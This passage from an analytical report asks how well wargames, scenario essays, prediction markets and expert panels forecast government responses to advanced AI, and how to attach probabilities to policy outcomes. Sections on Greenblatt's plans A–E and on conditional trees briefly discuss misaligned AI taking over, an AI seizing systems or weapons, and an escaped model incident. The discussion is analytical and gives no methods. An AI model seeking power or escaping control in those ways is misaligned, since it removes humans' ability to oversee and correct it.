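1. The teams negotiate, and each then chooses up to two policy actions, which can be anything its members think of. It also decides how to spend its research effort on AI.
2. The teams commit to their choices without knowing what the others have chosen, and they can keep some of them secret.
3. The facilitator, who runs the game, decides what happens, using dice and each team's money and its military, diplomatic and cyber power.
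4. New AI abilities appear, often with harmful side effects that the governments have to deal with.

The game usually ends when somebody builds what the designers call radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A final dice roll then helps decide whether that AI is safe.

Governments rarely responded well. They tended to react to the previous generation of AI, and some players were still working on misinformation while companies were automating large parts of the workforce. The world stability score, which starts at 7 out of 10, typically fell to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. When a government did take strong action early, it sometimes lost focus later. American elections made things worse because a change of party often broke the trust that existing agreements depended on.

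Agreements to slow down were rare, and usually at least one team with significant research capacity secretly broke them. In quite a few games, the losing side attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. In about a third of the more recent games, competition for chips led China to seize Taiwan's chip factories, which slowed AI down but didn't stop it.

No company team ever delayed deployment because of safety concerns, even though in almost all the games the facilitator explicitly asked the team about to deploy the most advanced AI whether it wanted to wait. Many of the players knew about the dangers of AI, and some worked on them professionally. That might make them more careful than real executives, but it is also easier to take risks with humanity when the worst outcome is losing a game.

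### What a game can show

Games are good at revealing moves that a lone author would miss. A forecaster who watches several losing teams launch cyberattacks should at least include that possibility, even if they had expected a country losing the race to try harder or negotiate. Players also discover gaps in a plan, such as a treaty that nobody can verify. One game is enough to reveal a possibility, because it shows that sensible people given those incentives might act that way.

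The share of games in which a treaty held can't be used as the probability that a real treaty would hold, because the games aren't random draws from the real future. Even if they were independent random draws, the sample is so small that a treaty holding in 10 of 43 games (23%) would be consistent with a probability anywhere from about 13% to 38%.

The game's rules partly determine its results. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed it so that companies race ahead unless governments take the initiative, so the finding that governments fall behind partly reflects that design. Similarly, an American team that tries to nationalise a company has to pass extra checks, which represent opposition in Congress or the courts. Making those checks easier to pass would make nationalisation more common in the game without changing how likely it is in reality.

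The facilitators have a lot of influence too. The three people who ran all 43 games also helped design the game and wrote the paper about it. They compared notes along the way, so their games and conclusions aren't independent of each other. They filled in a record of events after only 17 of the games, and they report most of their findings in terms such as "often" or "in quite a few games", which is sensible given the evidence but provides few numbers.

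The players also aren't the people they portray. At least 39 of the games included someone with expert knowledge, but mainly of AI and its governance. Few players can have known what it is like to face re-election or answer to the Politburo. The facilitators noticed that even American players struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to a president of the other. And because a game ends, a player who breaks a treaty on the last turn doesn't face the years of consequences that a real government would.

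The choice of teams also matters. In early versions, the designers added players who had no advanced AI and couldn't regulate those who did, but these players rarely changed the outcome. This may be weaker evidence against Buterin's hopes for the rest of the world than it seems, because facilitators judged what those players could achieve. If they didn't expect a city's air filters to matter, the filters wouldn't have mattered in the game.

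The statistics Harms asked for would be interesting, but they would describe the group's games, not how likely real outcomes are. They would be more useful for comparing two versions of a game. In Intelligence Rising, the facilitator sometimes asks each team in secret whether it will keep to a treaty and says how easy cheating would be, which depends on how much effort went into inspections. Someone could run twenty games with strong inspections and twenty with weak ones, assigning players at random and keeping everything else the same. If teams cheated half as often under strong inspections, that would be some evidence that inspections change what people in that position decide, though neither rate would be a forecast.

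## How well have predictions of government response held up?

Only forecasts made in advance can show whether anyone can predict how governments will respond, since games and stories only suggest possible responses. If nobody can, adding policy to a forecast does little to improve it. The record so far is short. The two best-known attempts have the same lead author, and many of the probabilities that panels and websites have assigned to AI laws are for dates still in the future.

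### Chip controls in "What 2026 Looks Like"

Kokotajlo wrote "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. The essay narrates each year from 2022 to 2026, a method he used again for *AI 2027*. In it, the United States restricts chip exports to China in mid-2024. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists this among the essay's errors, because the restrictions came in late 2022, about a year and a half sooner than Kokotajlo expected. Sleepwalk bias would produce an error in that direction, although the US was trying to hold back a rival, not to avert a disaster.

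The essay's other big political prediction did worse. Kokotajlo expected political groups to use AI for propaganda and censorship on a huge scale, until American liberals and conservatives used entirely separate technology. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had basically got this wrong. He usually attributes the error to governments, companies and campaigns being slower to use the technology than he feared, but he now has doubts about that explanation because people who run secret influence campaigns don't publish their results. He had also extrapolated the politics of 2021, when many technology companies seemed to favour the left. Some of them later supported Donald Trump, which nobody could have predicted by studying language models.

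Kokotajlo did much better on the technology. In the essay, text predictors become chatbots, chatbots learn to write notes to themselves before answering, and groups of AIs then check each other's work, all at roughly the right time. He told Collier that he had asked at each point what the obvious next step was. A government's next step is less obvious. Once the US had restricted chip exports, it could tighten the restrictions, loosen them or trade them for something else, and it has since both tightened and loosened them.

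Still, some of the essay's worst dates were about technology. It predicted that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but that happened in 2022, an error twice as large as the one about chips. Kokotajlo also expected new chip factories to open much faster than they did.

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) graded 35 of the essay's claims about 2022 to 2024. Its yearly figures add up to 19 correct, 9 partly correct or ambiguous, and 7 wrong. The technical claims seemed more accurate to the grader than the claims about society. That fits the examples above, but the grader spent only about an hour, relied mostly on intuition and didn't count the two kinds of claim separately.

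### How the authors graded AI 2027

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) found that quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. OpenAI's annual revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The best score on a popular coding test was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the predicted 85%. The race between the leading American companies was closer than predicted, with a lead of up to two months instead of three to nine.

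Governments do little in the scenario's 2025, so the first real test of its political predictions came when the exercise was repeated in August 2026. The new estimate of the overall pace was 70–90%, but the scenario contained two conspicuous errors about how people would react.

In the scenario's mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese leadership merges the country's AI projects and makes acquiring computing power a high priority. The scenario's authors saw no sign that this had happened, though they added that they aren't experts on China. Their forecast of Chinese technology was more accurate. The scenario puts China's best models about six months behind America's, and one measure gave a gap of about four months.

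Their biggest error was about how much the public would care about AI. The survey they had chosen to measure this showed no increase, although they thought AI was obviously a bigger issue than a year earlier and wondered whether they had picked the wrong measure. Later polls support that suspicion. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll from November's congressional elections in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But because the question combined AI with data centres, it would also count voters concerned only about their electricity bills. In another poll, in September, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, but that doesn't measure how much they care about the issue.

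The scenario may have been wrong about China partly because it overestimated the pace of AI progress. If the timing of the Chinese government's reaction depends on AI progress, slower progress should delay the reaction too. The scenario has China "wake up" in mid-2026, about 15 months after publication. At 75% of the predicted pace, the events of those 15 months would take 20 months, so China would not "wake up" until December 2026. Grading the policy prediction separately would then count the same delay twice.

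The scenario's predictions may have been more accurate for the United States. In Astral Codex Ten's summary, the government starts to take AI seriously in early 2027, possibly after seeing what it could do in cyberwarfare. In April 2026, Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that this helped to persuade the White House, which had wanted to minimise regulation, to back some safety measures. The cause resembled the one in the scenario, and the reaction came several months earlier than predicted, even though AI was developing more slowly than the scenario had forecast.

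The two works make about five political predictions that anyone could check by the end of 2026: chip controls, propaganda, Chinese consolidation, public concern and the American awakening. If we generously count the chip controls and the awakening as successes, two of the five were right. That is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%, even if we treat the five as independent, which they aren't. The errors also go in both directions, so a forecaster can't correct for them by moving every government response earlier or later.

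### What panels and prediction sites expected

Forecasts from panels and prediction sites cover narrower questions and include probabilities. In spring 2023, the forecasting site Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, held a workshop with about 20 forecasters and specialists. Five or six of them typically answered each question. Metaculus has since asked its users about European rules in *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023) and about American rules in *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* (Metaculus). *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (Metaculus, 2025) records the forecast for compulsory safety checks.

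The RAND Forecasting Initiative runs crowd forecasts, including *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation*. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) in its LEAP panel. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the results of a survey that closed on 10 June 2026.

| Question | Forecasters and date | Probability | Result by early December 2026 |
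|---|---|---|---|
| Will the US require reports of large training runs by 2026? | Metaculus workshop, 2023 | 15% | Apparently yes, in October 2023, but revoked in January 2025 |
| Will three of the largest AI companies jointly commit to constrain development or deployment before 2027? | Metaculus workshop, 2023 | 50% | Open, and arguable |
| Will the US and China sign a treaty on transparency about large training runs by 2030? | Metaculus workshop, 2023 | 16% | Open |
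| Will the EU AI Act regulate foundation models? | RyanBeck and colleagues, asked October 2023 | 99% at the end | Yes, July 2024 |
| Will the US pass a law regulating AI before 2026? | RAND Forecasting Initiative, December 2025 | 1% | No |
| Will the US require safety checks on AI models before 20 January 2029? | Metaculus, August 2025 | 35% | Open |
| Will a US law or executive order impose a new AI safety requirement in 2026? | Metaculus, July 2026 | 21% | Open until the end of the year |
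| Will the US, UK or EU restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds? | Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | 25% by 2028, 50% by 2030 | Open |

The correct forecasts in this table are weak evidence of forecasting skill. In Metaculus' *Will the US pass a federal bill on AI regulation*, four users gave a 5% chance that Congress would pass an AI law before 2026. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* shows that its crowd gave about 4% in May 2025 and 1% at the end. Both groups were right, but someone who had said 10% would have done nearly as well. That person would have given 90% to the actual outcome, compared with the final RAND crowd's 99%, so the result favours the crowd by a factor of only 1.1. Congress passes few laws on any subject, and correctly predicting another year without an AI law doesn't show that a forecaster would foresee the year when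 one passes.

The 99% forecast for the EU rules is not much evidence either, because by the end anyone could read the law. A forecast from October 2023, when the question opened, would be better evidence.

The workshop gave a 15% chance to a requirement that companies report large training runs. Some months later, President Biden ordered companies to report their largest training runs, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The order alone doesn't show that the forecast was wrong, since about one in seven events given a 15% chance should happen. But the forecast didn't allow for a rule that was adopted quickly and then revoked, and a model of policy needs the dates of both adoption and repeal. The same participants gave only a 45% chance that open-source developers would match GPT-4 by 2027, and developers did so in 2024. On this small sample, the workshop was too cautious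 about both technology and policy.

Forecasters have had particular trouble predicting the form a response will take. In June 2026 Trump signed an order inviting AI companies to submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release. Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute*, a betting market that copies Metaculus's result, quotes the criterion that the law or order must impose a safety requirement on a private entity. A voluntary review doesn't meet that criterion, and Metaculus lists the "watered down" order as a reason to expect a "no".

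Ten days later, the government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The LEAP survey had closed two days earlier, and the ban wouldn't have counted as a restriction on release anyway, because Anthropic had already released both models. So the government intervened twice in two weeks without settling either question. Precise wording makes a forecast easy to score, but a reader who later sees two answers of "no" could wrongly conclude that the government did nothing.

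Broader predictions are easier to get right. The State of AI report predicted that Trump would issue an order to ban state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. State of AI's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America* says the first half came true within two months, when Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. Trump had already said what he wanted and could act alone. The second half is still open because the court's decision depends on cases that may take years.

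### What institutions had done by December 2026

By early December 2026, powerful people had talked about slowing AI much more than they had acted to slow it. Counting speeches as policies would overstate the response, so calls for action, proposals, rules in force and measured effects need to be treated separately.

The calls grew much louder after OpenAI revealed its hacking incident in July. The petition that had encouraged Kokotajlo, "Pacing the Frontier", came out a week later. Its signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down in case that became necessary, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). In September, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, went further and argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies must improve AI more slowly.

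OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed and promised to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither endorsed the whole plan. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office says Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" on this when it chairs the G20 in 2027.

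Proposals are more specific than calls for action, but they don't bind anyone. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, sets out principles for a law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists them, including government power to block unsafe models and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful model can help develop its successor. Critics said the proposal wouldn't stop the most dangerous advances. Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligence, responded that laws are better than blog posts.

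Congress hasn't passed the laws. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. The Democrats have since won both chambers, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a rewrite of one of the main bills, the FRONTIER Act, that would add audits of AI systems that help build new ones. But Trump can veto whatever they pass, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) finds no clear consensus on what a final law should contain. AsiaOne reported in October that China's government had drafted export controls on 23 AI technologies.

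The clearest new rule in force is an interim one that the US Commerce Department issued on 16 November to stop Chinese developers from getting round the export controls by renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. Trump's June order is also in force, but it instructs government agencies and leaves companies free to refuse. In September Trump signed an accord with Altman, Amodei, Musk and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia, in which, according to AP, the companies mainly accepted voluntary measures such as safety audits. The 2023 workshop gave even odds to a joint commitment, and whether this accord qualifies depends on whether an audit counts as a constraint.

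Measured effects are the hardest to find. The chip rule is less than three weeks old, so its effect on Chinese AI is still a guess. An earlier decision shows the risk of inferring an effect from a rule. In December 2025 the US agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. According to Lau and colleagues, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, but none had shipped as of that month, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments. A forecaster who had correctly predicted the policy change, but assumed the approved chips would reach China by May, would have overestimated China's supply by nearly 880,000 chips.

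The measurable delays came from companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said the July hack had forced OpenAI to pause its training. Amodei says Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Nobody has shown how much safer these delays made the models.

### What a forecast from 2025 would have got wrong

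A scenario written in mid-2025 that assumed no new government policy would have missed the H200 decision, the order against state laws, the June review scheme, the ban on foreign users and the November chip rule. The first two removed restrictions or tried to, so the scenario would have missed loosening as well as tightening. It would have been right that Congress would pass no general AI safety law. The petition, Amodei's essays, the British compact and the Chinese draft wouldn't have contradicted it, because none of them is yet a policy in force.

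A scenario that assumed only "no substantial deliberate slowdown" would have done better. Anthropic's six weeks were deliberate, but they involved only one model at one company. The assumption would have caused very little error in a forecast of capabilities up to the end of 2026. Forecasting who could use which model in June, or where Chinese companies could rent chips in December, required knowing much more about policy.

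An ideal-governance scenario from 2025 would have erred in the other direction. It would probably have included compulsory testing, a power to block dangerous models and perhaps the start of a deal with China, none of which the US has. It would also have assumed a steadier government. The White House planned to sign its review order in May, dropped it for fear of slowing American companies, and then signed a version that cut the review period from up to 90 days to 30. When the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) asked 350 foreign policy experts about 2035, only 5% thought domestic institutions would keep up with AI.

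*AI 2040* can't be judged yet because the deal it describes comes after the 2028 election. Its assumption that the leading American companies would strongly oppose an agreement may already be too pessimistic, since several of their chief executives now say they want to slow down. But supporting a slower pace is much easier than accepting foreign inspectors, and Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

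The record gives some support to modelling policy, but only in broad terms. In 2025 a forecaster could reasonably have predicted that the White House would react to an AI with alarming hacking skills before Congress passed a safety law, and *AI 2027* came close to predicting this. A forecaster would have needed luck to predict the details, which were a voluntary review of up to 30 days, followed ten days later by a ban on foreign users.

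## How can uncertain policy be given probabilities?

If forecasters can predict policy only in broad terms, they should give probabilities to broad categories. They can sort possible futures by how seriously institutions take the danger, without guessing whether a safety review will last 30 days or 90. They can then estimate how likely each kind of future is and the risk in each.

### Five levels of political will

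Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts futures in this way to estimate the risk of misaligned AI taking over. Despite the title there are five levels, from A to E. Each needs less political will than the one before and gives developers less lead time, which is time they can spend on safety without losing the race. (These aren't the plans with the same letters in *AI 2040*.)

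The table combines the levels with three sets of weights. Only the takeover risks for Plans A and E come from Greenblatt. The other risks and all the weights are invented to show the arithmetic, and the risks rise in equal steps.

| Level | What institutions do | Risk of takeover | Equal weights | Hopeful weights | Gloomy weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Countries cooperate closely and gain about 10 years for safety work | 7% | 20% | 40% | 5% |
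| B | The US government secures 1–3 years | 24% (invented) | 20% | 40% | 5% |
| C | The leading AI company spends its lead of 2–9 months on safety | 41% (invented) | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| D | A small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power | 58% (invented) | 20% | 5% | 40% |
| E | Almost nobody makes a dedicated effort | 75% | 20% | 5% | 40% |
| Overall risk | | | 41% | 23% | 59% |

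The overall risk is the weighted sum from the start of this report. It more than doubles from the hopeful column to the gloomy one, although the risk at each level is the same in both.

Some results don't depend on the invented figures. Moving ten points of probability from Plan E to Plan A lowers the overall risk by 6.8 points, a tenth of the gap between their risks of 75% and 7%. If Plan E has a one-in-five chance, the overall risk is above 20% even if every other future is as safe as Plan A. Moving ten points from E to D, a smaller improvement in political will, lowers the overall risk by only 1.7 points, given the risks in the table.

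Greenblatt concludes that people should mainly work on Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most. Plan A is much safer, but preparing for a level helps only if the world ends up there. Research that would cut the risk at one level by five points would cut overall risk by two points if that level had a 40% chance, but by only a quarter of a point if it had a 5% chance. Greenblatt similarly distinguished between how good a plan is and how likely it is when he discussed *AI 2040* in July 2026. In remarks that thezvi quotes, he called its Plan A the best plan anyone had written up, said it "isn't likely to happen", and thought it worth pushing for anyway.

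Each of these estimates is one person's judgement. According to thezvi, Greenblatt was the second most accurate of 413 entrants in a 2025 contest on AI forecasting. But Sarma and colleagues warn that people who forecast well on short, precise questions may do badly on long, vague ones. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe under *AI 2040*'s Plan A at roughly 15%, about twice Greenblatt's 7%, although the plans and the outcomes are not quite the same.

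The levels would also need tighter definitions before several people could forecast them, because read literally they leave gaps. A company that spends eleven months of its lead on safety has done more than Plan C requires, and a government that secures five years falls between Plans B and A. The probabilities can add up to 100% only if the levels cover every possible future. The world might also move between levels, for example if a company team working alone under Plan D finds something so alarming that the government steps in.

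### Asking conditional questions

Forecasters usually get these probabilities by asking people pairs of conditional questions, such as how likely a disaster is if there is a treaty by 2030 and how likely it is if there isn't. They also ask how likely the treaty is and how likely a disaster is overall.

The four answers have to be consistent, so the interviewer can use them to catch mistakes. Suppose someone puts the overall risk at 20%, the chance of a treaty at 25% and the risk with a treaty at 10%. Futures with a treaty contribute 2.5 percentage points to the overall risk. The other 17.5 come from the 75% of futures without one, so the risk without a treaty must be about 23%. If the person had put the risk without a treaty at 40%, the overall risk would be 32.5%, and they would have to change at least one answer. The check can't show which answer is wrong, and it can't detect wrong answers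 that are consistent with each other.

Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions to officials. They also want planners to stop debating precise probabilities and prepare for scenarios that are plausible, serious and neglected. Defence planners, for example, prepare for a war over Taiwan even if they think it unlikely. Sarma and colleagues doubt that agencies will combine forecasting with planning unless senior officials tell them to.

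Given this advice, Greenblatt's levels are more useful than any overall figure, because an official can use them to ask what would move the country from Plan D to Plan C, and whether a measure designed for Plan A would still help if cooperation failed.

### Conditional trees

Choosing which conditions to ask about is hard because there are thousands of possible policies and events. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested one way to choose them at the Forecasting Research Institute. A conditional tree is a diagram in which each event makes the next more or less likely, ending in the outcome of interest. Here the outcome was AI-caused human extinction by 2100, which they defined as a population below 5,000.

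The team interviewed 21 experts, mostly on AI risk, and three superforecasters, for about an hour each:

1. The interviewee estimated the chance of extinction from AI by 2100.
2. The interviewee named events that would change this estimate a lot and had at least a 10% chance of happening, usually at three successive dates.
3. For each event they selected, the interviewee gave a new estimate of extinction on the assumption that it had happened.
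4. Afterwards, the team turned the events into questions that anyone could settle later.

The last step took a lot of work. For example, an interviewee might mention AI seeking power. The team turned that into the question of whether, by 2050, developers will have to try to disable or destroy an AI, at a cost of more than $5 million, after it does something like infiltrating key systems or taking control of weapons. Greenblatt's levels would need to be turned into similarly specific questions.

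The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely the event in each question was and how much each answer would change their view of extinction risk. The team ranked the questions by "value of information", which measures how much the answer is expected to change a person's belief.

One simple version of the measure is the average change in the risk estimate from learning whether a policy happens. Suppose the risk is 10%, a treaty has a 20% chance of happening, and the risk would be 4% with it and 11.5% without it. Learning whether the treaty happens would move the estimate by 6 points one time in five and by 1.5 points the rest of the time, or 2.4 points on average. A stronger treaty that cut the risk to 2% but had only a 1% chance of happening would move the estimate by about 0.16 points on average. It would matter more if it happened, but we would expect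 to learn much less by asking about it now.

Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. The most informative question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and meet an ineffectual response. It reduced the forecasters' uncertainty by about 6% on average, compared with 0.13% for a popular question about restrictions on computing power. So these forecasters expected to learn more from how institutions handled a real disaster than from whether one particular rule existed. But the top question combines deaths with a poor response, so its score doesn't show how much of the information comes from each.

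McCaslin and colleagues are cautious about the results because the sample was only eight people, who spent no more than a minute on each forecast. The experts were mostly very worried about AI while the superforecasters were not, so differences between the groups could come from their views or from their forecasting skill. The method is expensive, and the team suggests that shorter interviews, crowdsourcing or language models could make it cheaper.

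The team didn't require the links between events in the trees to be causal, and the interviewers didn't ask whether they were. A link means only that someone who learned of one event would change their estimate of the other. Such links are enough for finding warning signs but not for choosing a policy.

### The risk after a pause and the effect of a pause

A government is more likely to pause AI development when AI already looks dangerous. Futures with a pause could therefore contain more disasters than futures without one, even if pausing always helps.

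Imagine 1,000 possible futures, again with invented numbers. In 400 of them AI looks dangerous, and governments pause in half of those. In the other 600 it looks safe, and governments pause in only a tenth.

| | Futures | Chance of disaster | Disasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks dangerous, pause | 200 | 40% | 80 |
| Looks dangerous, no pause | 200 | 60% | 120 |
| Looks safe, pause | 60 | 5% | 3 |
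| Looks safe, no pause | 540 | 10% | 54 |

A pause lowers the risk by a third when AI looks dangerous and by half when it looks safe. Yet disaster occurs in 83 of the 260 futures with a pause (32%) and in 174 of the 740 without one (about 24%). Someone who compared only these two percentages would conclude that pausing adds eight percentage points of risk.

To find the effect of a pause, we have to change only the policy. If governments paused in all 1,000 futures, there would be 160 disasters in the dangerous group and 30 in the safe group, so the risk would be 19%. If they never paused, there would be 240 disasters in the dangerous group and 60 in the safe group, so the risk would be 30%. Pausing therefore lowers the risk by 11 percentage points.

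Statisticians write the difference like this:

P(disaster | pause) = sum over s of P(s | pause) × P(disaster | pause, s)

P(disaster | do(pause)) = sum over s of P(s) × P(disaster | pause, s)

Here s is whether AI looks dangerous or safe, and "do" means that somebody imposes the pause whatever the circumstances. The formulas differ only in the weights they give these two cases. AI looks dangerous in 77% of the futures where governments choose to pause, but in 40% of all futures.

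The ordinary conditional probabilities are still right for an all-things-considered forecast. Weighting the 32% risk with a pause by the 26% chance of a pause, and the 24% risk without one by the 74% chance of no pause, gives the correct overall risk of about 26%. The conditional probabilities mislead only when someone uses them to decide whether to pause. This mistake can also make a policy look better than it is, as in the example at the start of this report, where competent responses were most common in futures with slow and therefore safer progress.

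Greenblatt's risk estimates of 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E need the same care. Strong political will might appear mostly in futures where AI has already done something frightening, which would make Plan A look less effective than it is. Or it might appear mostly where progress is slow enough for governments to keep up, which would make Plan A look more effective than it is. As calculated earlier, moving ten points of probability from Plan E to Plan A lowers the overall estimate by 6.8 points, but a campaign that achieved this shift would lower the actual risk by that much only if the whole gap between the two estimates were due to what institutions do.

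### Betting on the result of a decision

Forecasters could let people bet instead of interviewing experts. In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents suggests a 30% chance. A decision market has a separate contract for each option and refunds bets on options that the decision-maker doesn't choose. In *My Best Idea*, the economist Robin Hanson (2026) dates the proposal to April 1996 and calls its use in government "futarchy".

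People sometimes try to get similar information from ordinary markets. Marginal Revolution's *From prediction markets to decision markets and beyond* (2026) does this for Graham Platner, a Democratic candidate whom traders thought might drop out. Suppose news raised the chance of Platner dropping out by 20 percentage points and the Democrats' chance of winning by 2 points (invented figures). If the news mattered only because it made dropping out more likely, the Democrats' chance of winning would be 10 points (2 ÷ 20) higher without Platner than with him. The post also estimates about 10 points, but notes that the news might have changed the Democrats' chances in other ways.

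The warning would be much more serious for AI policy. After an incident like OpenAI's escaped model in July 2026, traders might consider both a pause and a catastrophe more likely. The same calculation would then make pauses appear to cause catastrophes.

Direct bets on each option don't remove this problem. In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, the blogger Dynomight describes a play-money market from 2022. Traders put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used that year at 18% if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine, and the prices implied 5.4% if it didn't. The zone might have caused a war by bringing NATO and Russian aircraft into combat. But declaring it would also have shown that NATO's leaders were unusually aggressive, and so more likely to do other dangerous things. The prices can't separate these explanations. The post *Prediction Markets are Confounded* had made the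 general point in 2015.

### Two coins

Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that letting the market make the decision doesn't solve the problem, even though no politician's hidden temperament could then affect it. Suppose a market is used to choose which of two coins to toss, and the goal is to get heads. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and traders think there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. The coin whose contracts have the higher price gets tossed, and those contracts pay $1 if it lands heads. Everyone who bet on the other coin gets a refund.

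Coin A is slightly better, but traders should pay more for B. If someone discovers before trading ends that B always lands heads, its price will rise, the toss will go ahead and its owners will win. If someone discovers that B always lands tails, its price will collapse, but its owners will get their money back.

Bolton Bailey tried this with a real market in which the organiser revealed the truth about coin B a day before the close. Hanson acknowledges in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that traders did bid B far above A. The prices were right by the close because everybody knew by then what coin B was.

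Dynomight then proposed a version in which the prices could stay wrong until the end. Each day there is a one-in-30 chance that the market closes at once and a one-in-30 chance that the truth about coin B comes out. Before either happens, the two are equally likely to come first. If the close comes first, a contract on coin B is worth 59 cents. If the truth comes first, it pays $1 with a 59% chance and otherwise returns its price. Writing U for the fair price in dollars:

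U = ½ × 0.59 + ½ × (0.59 + 0.41 × U)

This gives a price of about 74 cents. Coin B would therefore be tossed even if coin A landed heads 70% of the time, which would lower the chance of heads by 11 percentage points.

A reader of Dynomight's post objected that the distortion should disappear for an option that is about to win, since its buyers can no longer count on a refund. The objection holds if traders can see the decision coming, but in the version with random closing they can't, and the worse option, B, wins.

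Dynomight also shows that changing the payouts doesn't help in general. Two traders may agree about what happens when the bet goes ahead but disagree about what would have happened in the cancelled cases had it gone ahead. Their bets earn the same, so their bids can't reveal this disagreement, and estimating the policy's effect requires that information.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson accepts that both coin markets give badly biased prices. He thinks the bias arises because new information arrives after traders set a price but before somebody decides. He says he has discussed this problem since 1999 and considers it avoidable. In the second coin market, for example, the organiser could hold a new market just before each possible closing time, with options to toss A, toss B or wait.

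Hanson's general rule in *Decision Selection Bias* is that conditional and causal estimates differ only if the decision-maker uses information that the prices don't contain. He therefore recommends letting insiders trade, announcing exactly when the decision will happen, and paying more for information just before then. He also argues that large distortions are uncommon. In his example of firing a chief executive, he had to choose the worst case to make the market recommend the wrong option.

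Dynomight asked in the comments whether Hanson was claiming that prices would generally match the causal probability. Hanson replied that the bets and the decision should use the same kind of conditional, but declined to say which kind. Their disagreement is more about how often real decisions resemble the coin example than about the example itself.

Decisions about AI often won't meet Hanson's conditions for decision markets, which seem much easier to meet in a company choosing between two products. A president considering a pause has intelligence reports and confidential test results that traders can't see, and officials could hardly trade on them in public without revealing secrets. No government is likely to let market prices determine its decision. A market on human extinction also couldn't pay its winners, so traders would have to bet on earlier events, such as the warning signs from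 a conditional tree.

### Separating the policy from its causes

The most reliable remedy is to make some decisions at random, as doctors do in a drug trial. Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die. If it lands on 1 to 19, the organiser refunds all bets and the decision-maker does as they like. On a 20, the bets stand and a coin toss decides. Traders then have a reason to estimate the policy's real effect, and the decision-maker gives up control only one time in 20.

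Hanson's less risky version randomly rejects about 5% of the changes that would otherwise go ahead, since missing a good change usually does less harm than making a bad one. This should give sound estimates of what happens without a change, but estimates of what happens with one could still be biased. One of his readers asked whether traders would also need to bet specifically on the random rejections. It seems they would, because ordinary rejections still happen for reasons that may affect the outcome.

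Governments could use chance in smaller AI policies, though none will decide on a treaty with China at random, and Dynomight hopes NATO never decides on a no-fly zone that way. For example, a regulator with enough staff to audit only half of the AI companies' new models could pick which ones to audit at random, then compare how many serious faults appear after release in the audited and unaudited models.

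When a policy can't be deliberately randomized, a nearly random outcome may be a substitute. Hanson has suggested election markets that count only if the vote is very close, because the winner is then almost a matter of luck. Forecasters could similarly ask what would happen if an AI law passed or failed by one vote. The estimate might not apply to other laws, though, because a law that barely passes may be enforced more weakly and be more likely to be repealed.

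Careful timing also helps rule out reverse causation. If a question asks about a pause next month and a disaster in the five years after it, the disaster can't have caused the pause. But a warning sign from last month could have caused the pause and also be evidence of the coming disaster.

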